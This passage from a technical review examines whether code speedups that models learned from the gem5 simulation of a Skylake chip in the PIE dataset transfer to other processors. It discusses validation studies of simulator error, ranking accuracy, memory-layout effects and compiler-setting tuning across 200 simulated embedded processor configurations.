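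Changes to data structures are harder to judge. Replacing a vector, C++'s standard growable list, with a fixed array saves work on any processor, because a vector allocates memory while the program runs and copies its contents when it outgrows that memory. The benefit of another edit, switching from a search tree to a hash map, depends more on the chip. A hash map usually finds an item in a few steps, whereas a search tree takes more steps as the collection grows, and each step may have to wait for memory. The hash map's advantage is therefore larger when the tree doesn't fit in the cache. For a small collection, the extra arithmetic of hashing could make the hash map slower on some chips.

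The miscellaneous class includes changes that look specific to a processor but may matter little. One original program prints a row of numbers and checks each time whether it has reached the last one, to leave out the final space. The optimised version restructures the loop to avoid the check. Most branch predictors would predict the check correctly, because its result stays the same until the last number, though removing it should in principle help more on a chip with a poor predictor. The same edit also replaced the C++ output function with the C one, which probably accounts for most of the gain.

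In 10 of the 120 cases, the speedup came from shrinking the constant that sets an array's size. Shypula and colleagues warn that these gains may be spurious, because the tests may not cover all the inputs that the problem allows. Preparing a smaller array takes less work on most processors, so the gains might well carry over. But the program may fail on a large input, and running the same tests on another processor would not reveal that.

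None of the published examples resembles matrix tiling, splitting a sum over several accumulators or choosing PEXT over ordinary instructions. The compiler settings may partly explain this, because without a flag such as -march=skylake, GCC doesn't use newer instructions such as PEXT unless the programmer requests them in the source code. The model therefore had little chance to learn the most chip-specific kind of optimisation.

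This suggests that most of what PIE-trained models learned would work on other x86 chips. But the evidence is limited because the sample counts edits, not the time they saved. So the average speedup of 6.86 can't be divided among the four classes, and a minority of edits may account for most of it.

Edits with small gains are the most at risk of losing them on another processor. Of the model's unsuccessful attempts, 11% were correct and faster but missed the 10% speedup threshold, 9% ran at the same speed as the original, and 10% were slower. Small differences in cache or instruction timing could move many of these programs from one group to another. Some of the model's programs were already slower on the simulated Skylake, so a slowdown on a second chip is not always a reversal.

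### How the simulator counts input and output

A quarter of the changes are to input and output. Kim and colleagues ran a rule-based detector over test programs and found that slow input and output was the most prominent problem there too. The usual fix is to replace C++'s standard cin and cout with scanf and printf from the older C library.

This can save time because, by default, cin stays synchronised with the C input functions, which adds instructions for each item the program reads. The program may also make fewer *system calls*, which are requests to the operating system. For example, ending each line with C++'s endl sends the output to the operating system immediately, while printf can collect many lines and send them together when it writes to a file.

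gem5 can treat system calls in two ways. In system-call emulation, gem5 carries out the request itself, so the operating system's instructions never run on the simulated processor and add almost nothing to its clock. In full-system mode, the simulated machine runs a real Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and its work takes simulated time. According to gem5's *spec tutorial*, full-system simulation is more realistic, especially for programs that interact heavily with the operating system.

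The choice can change which edit looks better. In the invented example below, one edit speeds up the library's own code, and the other mainly reduces the number of system calls. Times are in milliseconds.

| Invented example | Original | Faster library code | Fewer system calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the program and its libraries | 6 | 3 | 5.6 |
| Time in the operating system | 4 | 4 | 1 |
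| Speedup with emulated calls | 1 | 2.0 | 1.07 |
| Speedup in full-system mode | 1 | 1.43 | 1.52 |

With emulated calls, the first edit appears far better, and the second fails PIE's 10% filter. In full-system mode, both edits pass the filter and the second is slightly better. Training data based on the emulated timings would contain many examples of the first kind of edit and few of the second.

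It is unclear which mode PIE used. Shypula and colleagues call gem5 a "full system simulator", but that describes what the software can do, and it also offers emulation. They don't specify the mode in the instructions they released with the code, and the Skylake configuration comes with scripts for both modes, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a software directory. PIE's input and output speedups could therefore be too high or too low even for a real Skylake, however accurately the configuration models the chip itself.

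### Later work on the same simulated chip

ECO, published in October 2025, uses the same packaged copy of gem5 and its Skylake configuration, again with GCC 9.3 at -O3. It adds advice to the prompt instead of training a model to optimise code. A reasoning model compares the two programs in each of PIE's 4,085 high-quality pairs and explains why one is faster. For each new program, ECO retrieves the most relevant explanations and adds warnings from hand-written rules, such as a note that a sort inside a loop could be moved outside it.

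With this advice, OpenAI's o4-mini achieved a speedup of 7.81, compared with 1.99 when Kim and colleagues simply asked it for a faster program. Both figures are for the fastest of five attempts on a more balanced set of 255 test programs.

ECO shows that a model can be given lessons from the simulated Skylake as text, without changing its weights. Most of the published advice, such as storing results to avoid repeated calculations, is sensible on any processor. But the reasoning model is told only which of two programs is faster, and has to infer which differences were responsible. In one published example, it partly attributes the speedup to writing i < 10 instead of i <= 9, although an optimising compiler would normally make the two equally fast. A difference that helps only on Skylake could enter the collection of advice in the same way, with a plausible explanation that isn't specific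 to Skylake.

Kim and colleagues also tested ECO on 300 programs from Codeforces, a different contest site. The speedup from o4-mini was 4.55 with ECO and 1.41 without it. This is good evidence that ECO's advice carries over to new programs, but every timing came from the same simulated chip.

*LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search* (Anupam, Shypula and Bastani, 2025) relies on gem5 more heavily. Its method retrieves eight example pairs from PIE, has a model write one new version of the program for each pair, and times the new versions in gem5. It then repeats the process from the fastest correct version, for four rounds and 32 versions in all. The average speedup on PIE was 8.03× with GPT-4o and 9.18× with DeepSeek 3.2. The paper adopts PIE's benchmark and its use of gem5, so the timings probably come from the same simulated Skylake.

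A search of this kind has more chances to exploit the simulator than a single attempt does, because each round builds on a program selected for its speed in gem5, and small gains that exist only on the simulated chip can accumulate. To save time, Anupam and colleagues measured each program on five test inputs. Running times on these five had a correlation of 0.89 with those on the full set, which suggests that the search did not depend much on the choice of inputs. They did not make a similar comparison between processors.

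In *Investigating Execution-Aware Language Models for Code Optimization*, Di Menna, Traini and colleagues (2025) also used PIE's labels to train a much smaller model, CodeT5+, which has 220 million parameters. They trained it on 52,471 of the pairs and timed the programs in gem5, following PIE's procedure. The average speedup was 1.79. When they first taught the model how programs behave as they run, such as how often each line executes, speedups fell to between 1.52 and 1.76.

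### No results from a second processor

Shypula and colleagues point out that their framework could be applied to other platforms, such as Arm and RISC-V, without access to the hardware. The released software takes the processor's name as a setting ("X86-skylake" in their example), but they report no results from a second configuration. Kim and colleagues make the same point about Arm and RISC-V, and also report results only for Skylake.

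No published study appears to have retimed programs from a PIE-trained model on a real processor or a differently configured simulator, so the programs' transfer loss and rate of reversals are unknown.

The nearest evidence comes from a second experiment by Anupam and colleagues, who applied their search to Python programs and timed them on a rented Amazon server. With a small Qwen model, simply asking for faster code put the programs at the 78th percentile for speed on average, and the search raised this to the 88th. The search used new training pairs based on timings from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. The method can therefore work without gem5, but the code it produced for the simulated Skylake hasn't been tested elsewhere. Anupam and colleagues also say that similar systems are already in practical use, citing a 2025 article by several of PIE's creators. That use involves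 real processors, but it doesn't test whether code tuned on one processor is also faster on another.

A first test could use the PIE-trained models' outputs, which are public. With about 104 test inputs per problem, timing the 978 original programs and the chosen optimised versions on one new configuration would take about 203,000 runs, or 0.5% of the 42.8 million used to build the dataset. The timings would show how large the speedups are on the second chip and which optimised versions run slower than the originals.

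Timing all eight versions of each program would raise the total to about 915,000 runs, or 2%. One could then compare the version that was fastest on Skylake with the version that is fastest on the new chip. This would give a minimum for the transfer loss, because a model trained on timings from the new chip might write something faster than any of the eight.

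## How far a simulated processor is from the real chip

Code tuned on a simulated Skylake may speed up less than predicted even on a real Skylake, because no simulator reproduces a chip exactly. The difference between a program's simulated and real running times is the simulator's *model error*. Researchers have measured average errors for gem5 from about 3% to 136%, depending on the chip, the programs and how much work they put into adjusting the simulator. But an optimiser mainly needs the simulator to rank two versions of a program correctly, and a low average error doesn't guarantee that.

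### Errors measured against real chips

*Validation of the gem5 Simulator for x86 Architectures* (Akram and Sawalha, 2019) compared gem5 with an Intel Core i7-4770, a Haswell chip. Akram and Sawalha first configured gem5 from public information, as a new user would, and ran 21 *microbenchmarks*, tiny programs that each exercise one part of a processor. Gem5's instructions per cycle differed from the real chip's by 136% on average. After they changed settings and rewrote parts of gem5, the error fell below 6%.

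| Microbenchmarks | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 39% | 9% |
| Chains of dependent instructions | 8.5% | 5.4% |
| Independent arithmetic | 458% | 0.5% |
| Loads and stores | 38.7% | 7.7% |

Most of the 458% arose because gem5 mistakenly treated floating-point multiplications and divisions as additions, so simulated divisions ran about 21 times too fast. On a real chip, a loop that divides many numbers by the same value usually runs faster if it multiplies by the reciprocal instead. In the unmodified gem5, both versions would take about the same time, so an optimiser would measure little benefit from the change.

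Another error, in gem5's branch predictor, caused extra cache misses. One benchmark repeatedly reads 32 KB of data, exactly the size of the nearest cache, so it should almost never miss. The real chip had 0.1 misses per thousand instructions, while gem5 had 120. At the end of each pass through the data, the simulated predictor wrongly predicted that the loop would continue. The simulated chip then fetched one block too many, which pushed a useful block out of the cache. Akram and Sawalha fixed this by adding a loop predictor. Without the fix, the simulator's fault might lead an optimiser to avoid tile sizes that fill the cache.

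The final figure of 6% comes from the same microbenchmarks that guided the repairs, so it may not hold for ordinary programs. In an extreme case, *Portable Targeted Sampling Framework Using LLVM* (2025) adjusted a gem5 model of the Ampere Altra, an Arm server chip, until the error was below 5% on many microbenchmarks. On the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, a set of scientific programs, errors still exceeded 600%. The worst sample consisted mostly of Arm's paired memory instructions, which load or store two registers at once, and gem5 seems to break these into different internal steps than the real chip does. The model could therefore mispredict the effect of any code change that adds or removes these instructions.

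Walker, Bischoff and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware-Validated CPU Performance and Energy Modelling*, tested gem5's ready-made models of a Samsung phone chip on 45 programs. The simulated runtime was off by 40% on average. At 1 GHz, the error was 20% for the chip's small, simple Cortex-A7 core and 59% for its large out-of-order Cortex-A15 core.

The main cause was again the branch predictor. On the real Cortex-A15, it predicted 96% of branches correctly, compared with 65% in gem5. For one program, the real chip was right 99.9% of the time and gem5 less than 1%, and the simulated run took almost four times as long as the real one. After a later version of gem5 fixed a bug in the predictor, simulated runs went from 51% too slow on average to 10% too fast. Researchers could therefore get very different results depending on which version they used.

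A faulty branch predictor also changes which code looks fast. A programmer can often replace a branch with arithmetic that works out both outcomes and keeps one. Suppose a misprediction wastes 15 cycles and the replacement adds 3. gem5 mispredicts 35% of branches, so each branch loses 0.35 × 15 = 5.25 cycles on average and the replacement saves time. The real chip mispredicts 4%, so each branch loses 0.6 cycles on average and the replacement makes the program slower. An optimiser trained before the bug fix could have learned to remove branches almost everywhere, and many of those changes would have slowed programs on the real chip.

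Walker and colleagues also describe a 2014 study in which Gutierrez and colleagues modelled a Cortex-A15 in gem5, with average errors of 13% and 17% on two benchmark suites. Some hard-to-model features were off during those tests, such as *prefetching*, which loads data before the program needs it. Gutierrez and colleagues attributed most of the remaining difference to *specification error*, which means wrong settings caused by missing information about the chip.

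Accuracy can also differ between parts of the same simulator. In *Validating gem5's Memory Components*, Samani and Lowe-Power (2022) confirmed that gem5's models of caches and ordinary DDR memory were accurate, but found that its model of high-bandwidth memory differed significantly from their reference.

### Wrong settings that improve the average

Correcting a setting can make a simulator less accurate. Walker and colleagues noticed that gem5's model of the Cortex-A15 had 64 entries in the table that stores recent address translations for instructions, while the real chip has 32. Changing the setting to 32 made the total error significantly larger. The model's faulty branch predictor was causing extra misses in this table, and the table's larger size had partly offset them.

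The Skylake configuration that PIE uses has a version with deliberately wrong settings. The project's README, darchr's *gem5 skylake config*, describes three models of the core. One follows Skylake's published specifications, one adjusts them to compensate for features that gem5 lacks, and one has the largest possible widths and the shortest delays. The project's *configuration details* list the adjustments.

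| Setting | Real Skylake | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline width | 4 | 7 |
| Units for simple integer operations | 4 | 7 |
| Latency of an integer multiplication, in cycles | 4 | 2 |

The greater width makes up for gem5's lack of *micro-op fusion*, in which the real chip combines some simple internal steps into one. Without fusion, gem5's pipeline has to handle more steps. But the extra width is the same for all code, while the benefit of fusion depends on the instructions. A loop with many steps that can fuse may need the extra width to match the real chip's speed, but a loop with none may appear too fast, because the simulated pipeline is 75% wider than the real one.

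The multiplication setting could directly mislead an optimiser. Consider a loop that multiplies a long list of integers together, using one multiplier that can start a new operation every cycle. By the rule for accumulators, a latency of 4 cycles calls for four running products, and a latency of 2 calls for two. In the adjusted model, both versions take one cycle per number. With the hardware latency in the table, the version with two products takes two cycles per number, while the version with four still takes one. An optimiser that stopped at two products because the model showed no further gain would produce code that takes twice as long as necessary at the hardware latency.

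It is unclear whether this affects PIE. Shypula and colleagues call their configuration "Verbatim", which isn't the name of any of the three models.

### Why the average error is the wrong figure

*Ithemal*, by Mendis, Renda and colleagues, points out that compilers usually need to know which version of a piece of code is fastest, not how long each one takes. The paper compares tools that predict the speed of a *basic block*, a run of instructions with no branches, including llvm-mca, a small simulator from the LLVM compiler project, and IACA, Intel's own analyser. On Haswell, llvm-mca had the slightly lower average error, 20.0% against 20.9%. But IACA was better at putting blocks in order of speed, with a rank correlation of 0.917 against 0.890 (1 means a perfect order), so it would have been the better choice for an optimiser.

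A small error on one type of instruction can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, one version of a program looks up answers in a table and the other calculates them. Times are in cycles and simply add up.

| Invented example | Table lookup | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Loads on the real chip | 600 | 100 |
| Everything else on the real chip | 400 | 930 |
| Real total | 1,000 | 1,030 |
| Simulated total, loads 10% too slow | 1,060 | 1,040 |
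| Simulated total, everything 30% too slow | 1,300 | 1,339 |

The table lookup is 3% faster than the calculation on the real chip. A simulator that makes memory loads 10% too slow has an average error of 3.5% on these two programs, but it shows the calculation as faster. A simulator that makes everything 30% too slow still shows the table lookup as faster.

The simulator ranks two versions of the code wrongly when its percentage error on an instruction, multiplied by the difference in the time they spend on it, exceeds the real gap between them. In this example, the error is 10% of 500 cycles, or 50 cycles, which exceeds the real gap of 30. If both versions spent the same time on loads, the error would not change their ranking. Changes that replace one kind of work with another, such as memory access with arithmetic, are therefore the most likely to be ranked wrongly.

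A simulator can also be close to the real chip on average but wrong about how much programs differ. When Walker and colleagues raised the Cortex-A15's clock speed from 600 to 1,800 MHz, programs ran 2.7 times faster on average on the real chip and 2.9 times faster in gem5. But the speedups of different groups of programs ranged from 2.1 to 3.2 on the real chip, and only from 2.8 to 3.0 in gem5. Part of the reason may be that gem5's main memory responded too quickly. A faster clock helps little while a program is waiting for memory, and the simulated programs spent less time waiting.

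### Fitting the settings to measurements

One can time many programs on the real chip and search for settings that reproduce the measured times, instead of looking up each setting. *DiffTune* (Renda, Chen and colleagues, 2020) did this for llvm-mca, which has 11,265 parameters for the 837 instructions in the paper's data. There are too many combinations to try them all, and a simulator does not directly show how to change its parameters to reduce the error.

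Renda and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate llvm-mca. The network learned to predict the timing llvm-mca would give for a basic block with a random set of parameters. Unlike llvm-mca, the network is a smooth function, so they could calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect its output. They used these calculations to adjust the parameters step by step until the network's predictions were close to measured times for about 230,000 blocks. Finally, they rounded the parameters where necessary and put them back into llvm-mca.

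The average error over four chips fell from 30.0% with settings chosen by experts to 24.6%, but the ranking got worse on all four. Renda and colleagues measure ranking with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs. The last two columns convert tau into the share of pairs in the wrong order, which is (1 − tau)/2 if there are no ties.

| Chip | Error, expert settings | Error, fitted settings | Pairs misranked, expert | Pairs misranked, fitted |
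|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Ivy Bridge | 33.5% | 25.4% | 11% | 13% |
| Intel Haswell | 25.0% | 23.7% | 11% | 13% |
| Intel Skylake | 26.7% | 23.0% | 11% | 13% |
| AMD Zen 2 | 34.9% | 26.1% | 10% | 16% |

The fitting process minimised the average error and did not reward correct ordering. The blocks in a pair are mostly unrelated code, often with very different running times. Two versions of the same code would usually be closer in speed and so harder to rank, although some of their errors would cancel.

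Many of the fitted values make little physical sense. On Haswell, 251 of the 837 instructions received a latency of zero, compared with one in the expert settings. Zero can be a reasonable approximation. For an instruction that saves a register to the stack, the simulator predicted 1.03 cycles for a short block with the fitted value of zero and 2.03 with the expert value of 2, while the real time was 1.01. But if a multiplication or an addition had a latency of zero, a long chain of dependent operations would take no extra time in the simulator, so it would show no benefit from splitting a calculation over several accumulators.

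Other values barely affect the fit. The *reorder buffer*, which limits how many instructions can be in progress, was fitted at 144 entries, while the expert setting was 192. With the expert settings, any size above 70 gives the same error, because llvm-mca assumes that all data is in the nearest cache and instructions never wait long. The measurements therefore can't determine this value, and a simulator that modelled slow memory might need a very different one.

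Using measured values doesn't always make a simulator accurate either. When llvm-mca used latencies measured on a real Haswell, its error was between 103% and 218%, depending on whether it took the lowest, middle or highest measurement for each instruction. A real instruction can produce two results at different times, but llvm-mca accepts only one latency per instruction, so no single value is correct. Renda and colleagues got the best results by fitting only the latencies and leaving all other settings at their expert values, which reduced the error on Haswell to 16.2% and the share of misranked pairs to about 9%.

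Changing a simulator's settings cannot add a feature that it lacks. For example, Intel chips recognise certain instructions that only set a register to zero and handle them separately. Mendis and colleagues measured 32 cycles for 100 repetitions of one such instruction, while llvm-mca predicted 100.

Coding agents can now change a simulator's code as well as its settings. In *BOOMerang*, Hermida-Rivera, Toubes and colleagues (2026) had agents edit gem5 to match BOOM, an open-source processor core. They compared gem5 with a simulation of BOOM's *RTL*, the detailed circuit description from which engineers make a chip. The final run took two days and cost about $1,560 in model fees. After it, gem5's instructions per cycle differed from the RTL simulation's by 2.8% on average, and by 3.6% on 130 samples from larger programs that the agents had not seen.

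This is far better than the older results, but the conditions were favourable. The agents could read BOOM's complete design, and the reference used an idealised, fast main memory. Intel doesn't publish Skylake's design, so agents would have to work from documentation and timings of the real chip.

### Searching for fast code also finds errors

Early in the BOOMerang project, the agents were making gem5 more accurate on 36 microbenchmarks visible to them, but its accuracy on a hidden set of 42 other programs soon stopped rising. Hermida-Rivera and colleagues then had agents write programs to expose the remaining differences between gem5 and BOOM. They added 50 of these to the visible set over four rounds, and each round increased the average error on that set. Correcting the newly exposed errors didn't make gem5 more accurate on the hidden programs. Its accuracy on them improved markedly only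 after the researchers added 22 longer and more varied programs to the visible set.

These agents were looking for errors on purpose, but an optimiser can also find them by accident. The version with the shortest simulated time may just be the one whose running time on the real chip the simulator underestimates most.

Suppose many versions of a program run at the same speed on the real chip, and the simulator's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3%. In simulation, the best of eight versions will appear about 4% faster than average, and the best of 1,000 about 10% faster. The average error on a fixed set of benchmarks therefore understates the error on the programs a search selects, and a search that tries many versions needs a more accurate simulator than one that tries few. Timing the best few versions on a real chip before choosing between them would catch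 many of these mistakes.

### Repeatable timings and memory layout

Even a perfect model of a chip could give a misleading timing, because a program's speed depends on where its code and data lie in memory. Two pieces of data may map to the same place in a cache, as the rows of a tile did in the direct-mapped cache, and two branches may share an entry in the branch predictor. Whether this happens depends on small details unrelated to the program's logic.

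Mytkowicz and colleagues studied two such details in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009). One was *link order*, the order in which the build process joins the compiled parts of a program. The other was the total size of the *environment variables*, short text settings that the operating system copies into a program's memory before it starts. Increasing their size shifts the program's stack, where it keeps temporary data.

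Mytkowicz and colleagues found that changing only the total size of the environment variables altered the runtime of a tiny test program by as much as 300%. The measured effect of compiling a Perl-based benchmark with -O3 instead of -O2 ranged from roughly 10% slower to roughly 10% faster, so researchers with different setups could reach opposite conclusions about the same optimisation. The problem appeared on two Intel chips and in m5, a predecessor of gem5. Simulation removed the random noise from the timings, but not the effect of memory layout.

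A deterministic simulator with a fixed setup measures each program's running time in only one memory layout. The invented timings below, in milliseconds, show how this can hide a real improvement.

| Invented example | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Setup 3 | Setup 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 100 | 104 | 98 | 106 | 102 |
| Edited program | 103 | 97 | 99 | 101 | 100 |

The edit makes the program 2% faster on average, but a simulator that always uses the first setup would show the program as 3% slower on every run. Edits also change the layout, since adding one instruction moves the code after it. A measured speedup therefore includes the effect of moving code as well as the effect of the edit. Some pairs in PIE may have passed its 10% filter partly because code moved.

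One remedy is to vary the layout during the run. Curtsinger and Berger published a tool in 2013, Stabilizer, that places a program's functions, stack data and other memory at random positions and repeatedly moves them. Each run samples many layouts, so any one layout has little influence on the total time, and standard statistical tests can separate a real improvement from chance. Across a suite of standard benchmarks, they found that LLVM's -O2 setting had a significant effect compared with -O1, but they could not distinguish the effect of -O3 over -O2 from random noise. This result is for the suite as a whole, so -O3 may still help individual programs.

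One could do something similar in gem5 without Stabilizer by building each program with several link orders, running it with several environment sizes and averaging the simulated times. Ten layouts would take about ten times as much simulation, so it may make sense to do this only when two versions are close in speed. Averaging would not correct errors in the model of the chip, however, because a division that is 21 times too fast is too fast in every layout.

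## Compiler settings tuned across 200 simulated processors

PIE's timings come from one simulated chip, so they can't show how a tuned program would run on another. Compiler settings are easier to study because a script can generate a thousand of them and time each one on every simulated chip. *Portable Compiler Optimisation Across Embedded Programs and Microarchitectures using Machine Learning* (Dubach, Jones and colleagues, 2009) did this for 200 configurations of one processor. The best settings depended on both the program and the chip. A model given a short description of a new chip could still choose settings that gave about two thirds of the possible improvement.

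### Searching through compiler settings

A compiler such as GCC improves a program in separate steps, or *passes*. For example, *inlining* replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code, and *loop unrolling* repeats the body of a loop several times so that the program checks less often whether to stop. *Instruction scheduling* reorders instructions so that fewer of them wait for earlier results. Users can switch most passes on or off with flags, and some passes have numerical limits, such as the size of the largest function to inline. An optimisation level such as -O3 is a preset combination of these settings.

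It is hard to work out better settings than -O3 by reasoning alone. GCC has hundreds of flags and, as *WarmTuner* (2026) explains, the effect of one flag often depends on the program and on which other flags are on. *Iterative compilation* instead compiles the program with many different settings, times each version and keeps the fastest. As with ATLAS, the search has to start again for every new chip.

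Dubach and colleagues compiled each program with 1,000 random settings of GCC 4.2, out of 642 million possible combinations of passes. They saw almost no further improvement beyond that number, so the version that runs fastest on a given simulated processor can be treated as the program's optimum for that processor.

The chips are variants of Intel's XScale, a simple embedded processor that executes instructions in order. The researchers varied its two nearest caches, one for instructions and one for data, and its *branch target buffer*, a table of where earlier branches led.

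| Parameter | Range | Real XScale |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each cache | 4 to 128 KB | 32 KB |
| Possible places for each address | 4 to 64 | 32 |
| Size of a cache block | 8 to 64 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Entries in the branch target buffer | 128 to 2,048 | 512 |
| Possible places for each entry | 1 to 8 | 1 |

Each value is double the one before it, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 versions of each cache and 5 × 4 = 20 versions of the buffer. That makes 120 × 120 × 20 = 288,000 configurations, from which the researchers drew 200 at random. They used the simulator Xtrem, which other researchers had checked against a real XScale, and estimated with a separate tool how much longer a larger cache takes to respond.

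The tests used all 35 programs in MiBench, a collection of typical embedded software such as sound, image and encryption tools. Running each program with 1,000 settings on each of the 200 chips took 7 million simulations.

### How the model chooses settings for a new chip

The model has to choose settings for a program and a chip that are both new to it. It finds similar cases in its training data and uses the settings that worked for them.

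It describes each pair of program and chip with 19 numbers. Eight are the hardware parameters, counting the two caches separately. The other 11 are *performance counters*, which record what happens inside the chip during one run of the program compiled with -O3. They include instructions per cycle, how often each cache misses and how busy the arithmetic units are.

For each training pair, the researchers kept the fastest 5% of the 1,000 settings and counted how often each pass was on among those 50. If inlining is off in 45 of them, for instance, "off" has a 90% probability of being a good choice. The method treats each pass as independent of the others. Dubach and colleagues acknowledge that passes do interact, but expect these interactions to matter less among settings that are already good.

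To choose settings for a new pair, the user runs the program once on the new chip with -O3 and collects the 19 numbers. The model finds the seven training pairs with the most similar numbers and averages their probabilities, giving each pair a weight proportional to

e^(−distance)

where the distance measures how much the two sets of numbers differ. For each pass, it then picks the value with the highest average probability.

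Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two neighbours, at distances 0 and 1. Their weights are 1 and 0.37, or 73% and 27% of the total. If inlining has a 20% probability of being a good choice for the first and 80% for the second, the weighted average is 0.73 × 20% + 0.27 × 80%, or about 36%. The model therefore turns inlining off.

For each pair of one program and one chip, the researchers trained the model on all the other programs and chips, then had it predict settings for that pair. The test is fair, but it mostly measures how well the model predicts within the range of its training data. The 200 chips had only six possible instruction-cache sizes, so the training data almost certainly included other chips with the same cache size as the one left out.

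### How much of the gain the model captured

Averaged over all programs and chips, code ran 1.23 times as fast with the best settings as with -O3, and 1.16 times as fast with the model's settings. The ratio suggests that code took about 6% longer to run with the model's settings than with the best settings for each chip. Iterative compilation would need about 50 runs on the new chip to do as well as the model, which needs one.

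The gains differed widely between programs. The best settings made the encryption program rijndael_e 1.2 to 4.8 times faster, depending on the chip. They made the program called search 2.2 times faster on average, while the model's choices made it 1.94 times faster. For rawcaudio, almost no setting was better than -O3, and the model's choices made it 3% slower.

The model captured only 30% of the available gain on crc. This program's main loop updates a pointer in memory on every pass. If the compiler inlines aggressively enough, it can keep the pointer in a register and avoid many memory accesses. None of the 11 counters reveals this opportunity, so the model could not detect it. Dubach and colleagues suggest adding features of the source code to the model's input.

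The worst settings gave an average speedup of 0.7, and in one case 0.2, which means the program took five times as long as with -O3. Reusing settings tuned on another chip would probably do less harm, because settings that performed well on one chip are unlikely to be the very worst on another.

The researchers also tested the approach while varying two more parameters, clock speed (200 to 600 MHz) and pipeline width (1 or 2). The best settings now averaged 1.24 times the speed of -O3. The model reached 1.14, more than half of the available gain, even though its hardware description included neither new parameter. It could respond to them only through their effects on the performance counters.

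### Why small instruction caches reverse some choices

Of the eight hardware parameters, instruction cache size had the largest effect on which settings were best. Inlining and unrolling both copy code, which saves work but makes the program larger, so it takes up more space in the cache. The invented example below shows how inlining can help on one chip and do great harm on another.

A loop contains 3 KB of its own code and calls a 512-byte function from eight places. The loop and function take up 3.5 KB without inlining and 7 KB with it, because inlining puts a copy of the function in each of the eight places. Suppose each instruction takes 4 bytes and one cycle, each call adds 10 cycles, and each 32-byte block missing from the cache adds 20 cycles. One pass through the loop takes the following number of cycles.

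| Invented example | 32 KB instruction cache | 4 KB instruction cache |
|---|---|---|
| Without inlining | 1,872 | 1,872 |
| With inlining | 1,792 | 6,272 |

Inlining saves 80 cycles, or about 4%, on the larger cache. The 7 KB loop doesn't fit in the smaller cache. As with the oversized matrix tile, all 224 blocks miss on every pass, so the program takes more than three times as long.

Dubach and colleagues found this pattern in their simulations. The 15 or so configurations with the most to gain over -O3 all had small instruction caches, and the model learned to turn off inlining and scheduling for them. Scheduling can make a program larger even though it only reorders instructions. Some orders require more values to be available at the same time, so the compiler spills more of them to memory, which takes extra instructions.

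Aggressive inlining and unrolling worked best with a large instruction cache. GCC used the same rules for both whatever the cache size, so the researchers recommended taking the size into account.

The 32 configurations with the least to gain had small data caches. GCC had very few passes that change how a program accesses its data, so compiler settings could do little for them. An optimiser that edits source code has more options, including cache blocking, so the study may underestimate how much the data cache matters for such optimisers.

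### Tuning on one chip and running on the others

Dubach and colleagues' 2009 study does not include a table of transfer losses between the 200 chips, but its simulations provide all the timings needed to make one, because every setting ran on every chip. For each program, one could take the fastest setting on each chip and look up its runtime on the other 199, giving 39,800 transfer losses.

The published results hint at what the table would show. A program called search gained a similar amount from tuning on most chips, so much of its gain may come from settings that suit the program everywhere. The music player madplay gained little on average but up to a factor of 2.4 on certain chips. The best set of passes for madplay also changed when the researchers shrank the XScale's instruction cache, and again when they shrank its data cache as well. Settings tuned for madplay on one chip are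 therefore more likely than those for search to work less well on another.

Dubach, Jones and O'Boyle (2008) reported an earlier, one-way version of this test in *Exploring and Predicting the Architecture/Optimising Compiler Co-Design Space*, using the same range of chips and programs with GCC 4.1. For each program, they selected the settings that came within 5% of the best on the standard XScale, then ran them on the other configurations. They measured the *energy-delay product*, which is the energy a program uses multiplied by its runtime, and compared it with the result at -O1, a lower optimisation level that did as well as -O3 on average in their tests.

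They report how far the XScale settings were from the best on each chip. The longer version of the paper, *Exploring and Predicting the Effects of Microarchitectural Parameters and Compiler Optimisations* by Dubach, Jones and O'Boyle, explains that 0% on this scale means as good as the best settings and 100% means no better than -O1. A distance of 15% therefore means that the program lost 15% of the possible gain, not that it ran 15% slower. The last column below roughly converts this distance into a transfer loss, assuming that tuning could reduce the energy-delay product by 28% on every chip, as it did on the standard XScale.

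| Share of configurations | Distance from the best | Approximate loss in energy-delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half | At least 15% | At least 1.06 |
| A quarter | At least 40% | At least 1.16 |
| A tenth | More than 100% | More than 1.39 |

Settings tuned for the XScale kept most of their benefit on many of the chips, but were worse than -O1 on a tenth of them. The selected settings could already be up to 5% short of the best on the XScale itself, so the change of chip doesn't explain all of the shortfall on the others. The range of chips also extends beyond the processors of the time, and going from a 32 KB cache to a 4 KB one is a much bigger change than most users would encounter when replacing a processor.

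The results in the table concern energy and runtime together. For runtime alone, the longer paper gives the example of toast, a speech-compression program. The settings that were best on the standard XScale made toast slower than -O1 did on some other configurations.

### Modelling settings and hardware together

*Microarchitecture Sensitive Empirical Models for Compiler Optimizations* (Vaswani, Thazhuthaveetil and colleagues, 2007) tested a more complex, out-of-order processor. The researchers varied 14 GCC settings and 11 hardware parameters, including pipeline width, cache sizes and main memory delay. They simulated each program at 400 carefully chosen combinations and trained a small neural network to predict its runtime for any other combination. On 100 new combinations, the predictions were off by 4.1% on average.

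The researchers then searched the network's predictions for the best settings on three processors. The small one had a width of 2 and an 8 KB instruction cache. The other two had a width of 4, with instruction caches of 32 KB and 128 KB. Here are some of the chosen settings for three of the benchmark programs.

| Program and pass | Small chip | Medium chip | Large chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| art, inlining | On | Off | Off |
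| vpr, unrolling | On | Off | Off |
| mesa, unrolling | Off | Off | On |
| mesa, scheduling | On | Off | Off |

Mesa's unrolling settings fit the idea that larger caches favour larger code, but those for art and vpr contradict it. Instruction cache size alone therefore cannot predict the best settings, even if it is the most useful single fact about the chip. Some of these differences may also have little effect on speed, since a search can choose either value of a setting that barely matters. Vaswani and colleagues did not run the settings for one chip on another, which would have shown whether the differences affect speed.

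On the medium chip, the chosen settings made programs 9.5% faster than -O3 on average and 19% faster at best. The predictions were less accurate for the large chip, which was at the edge of the range the network was trained on.

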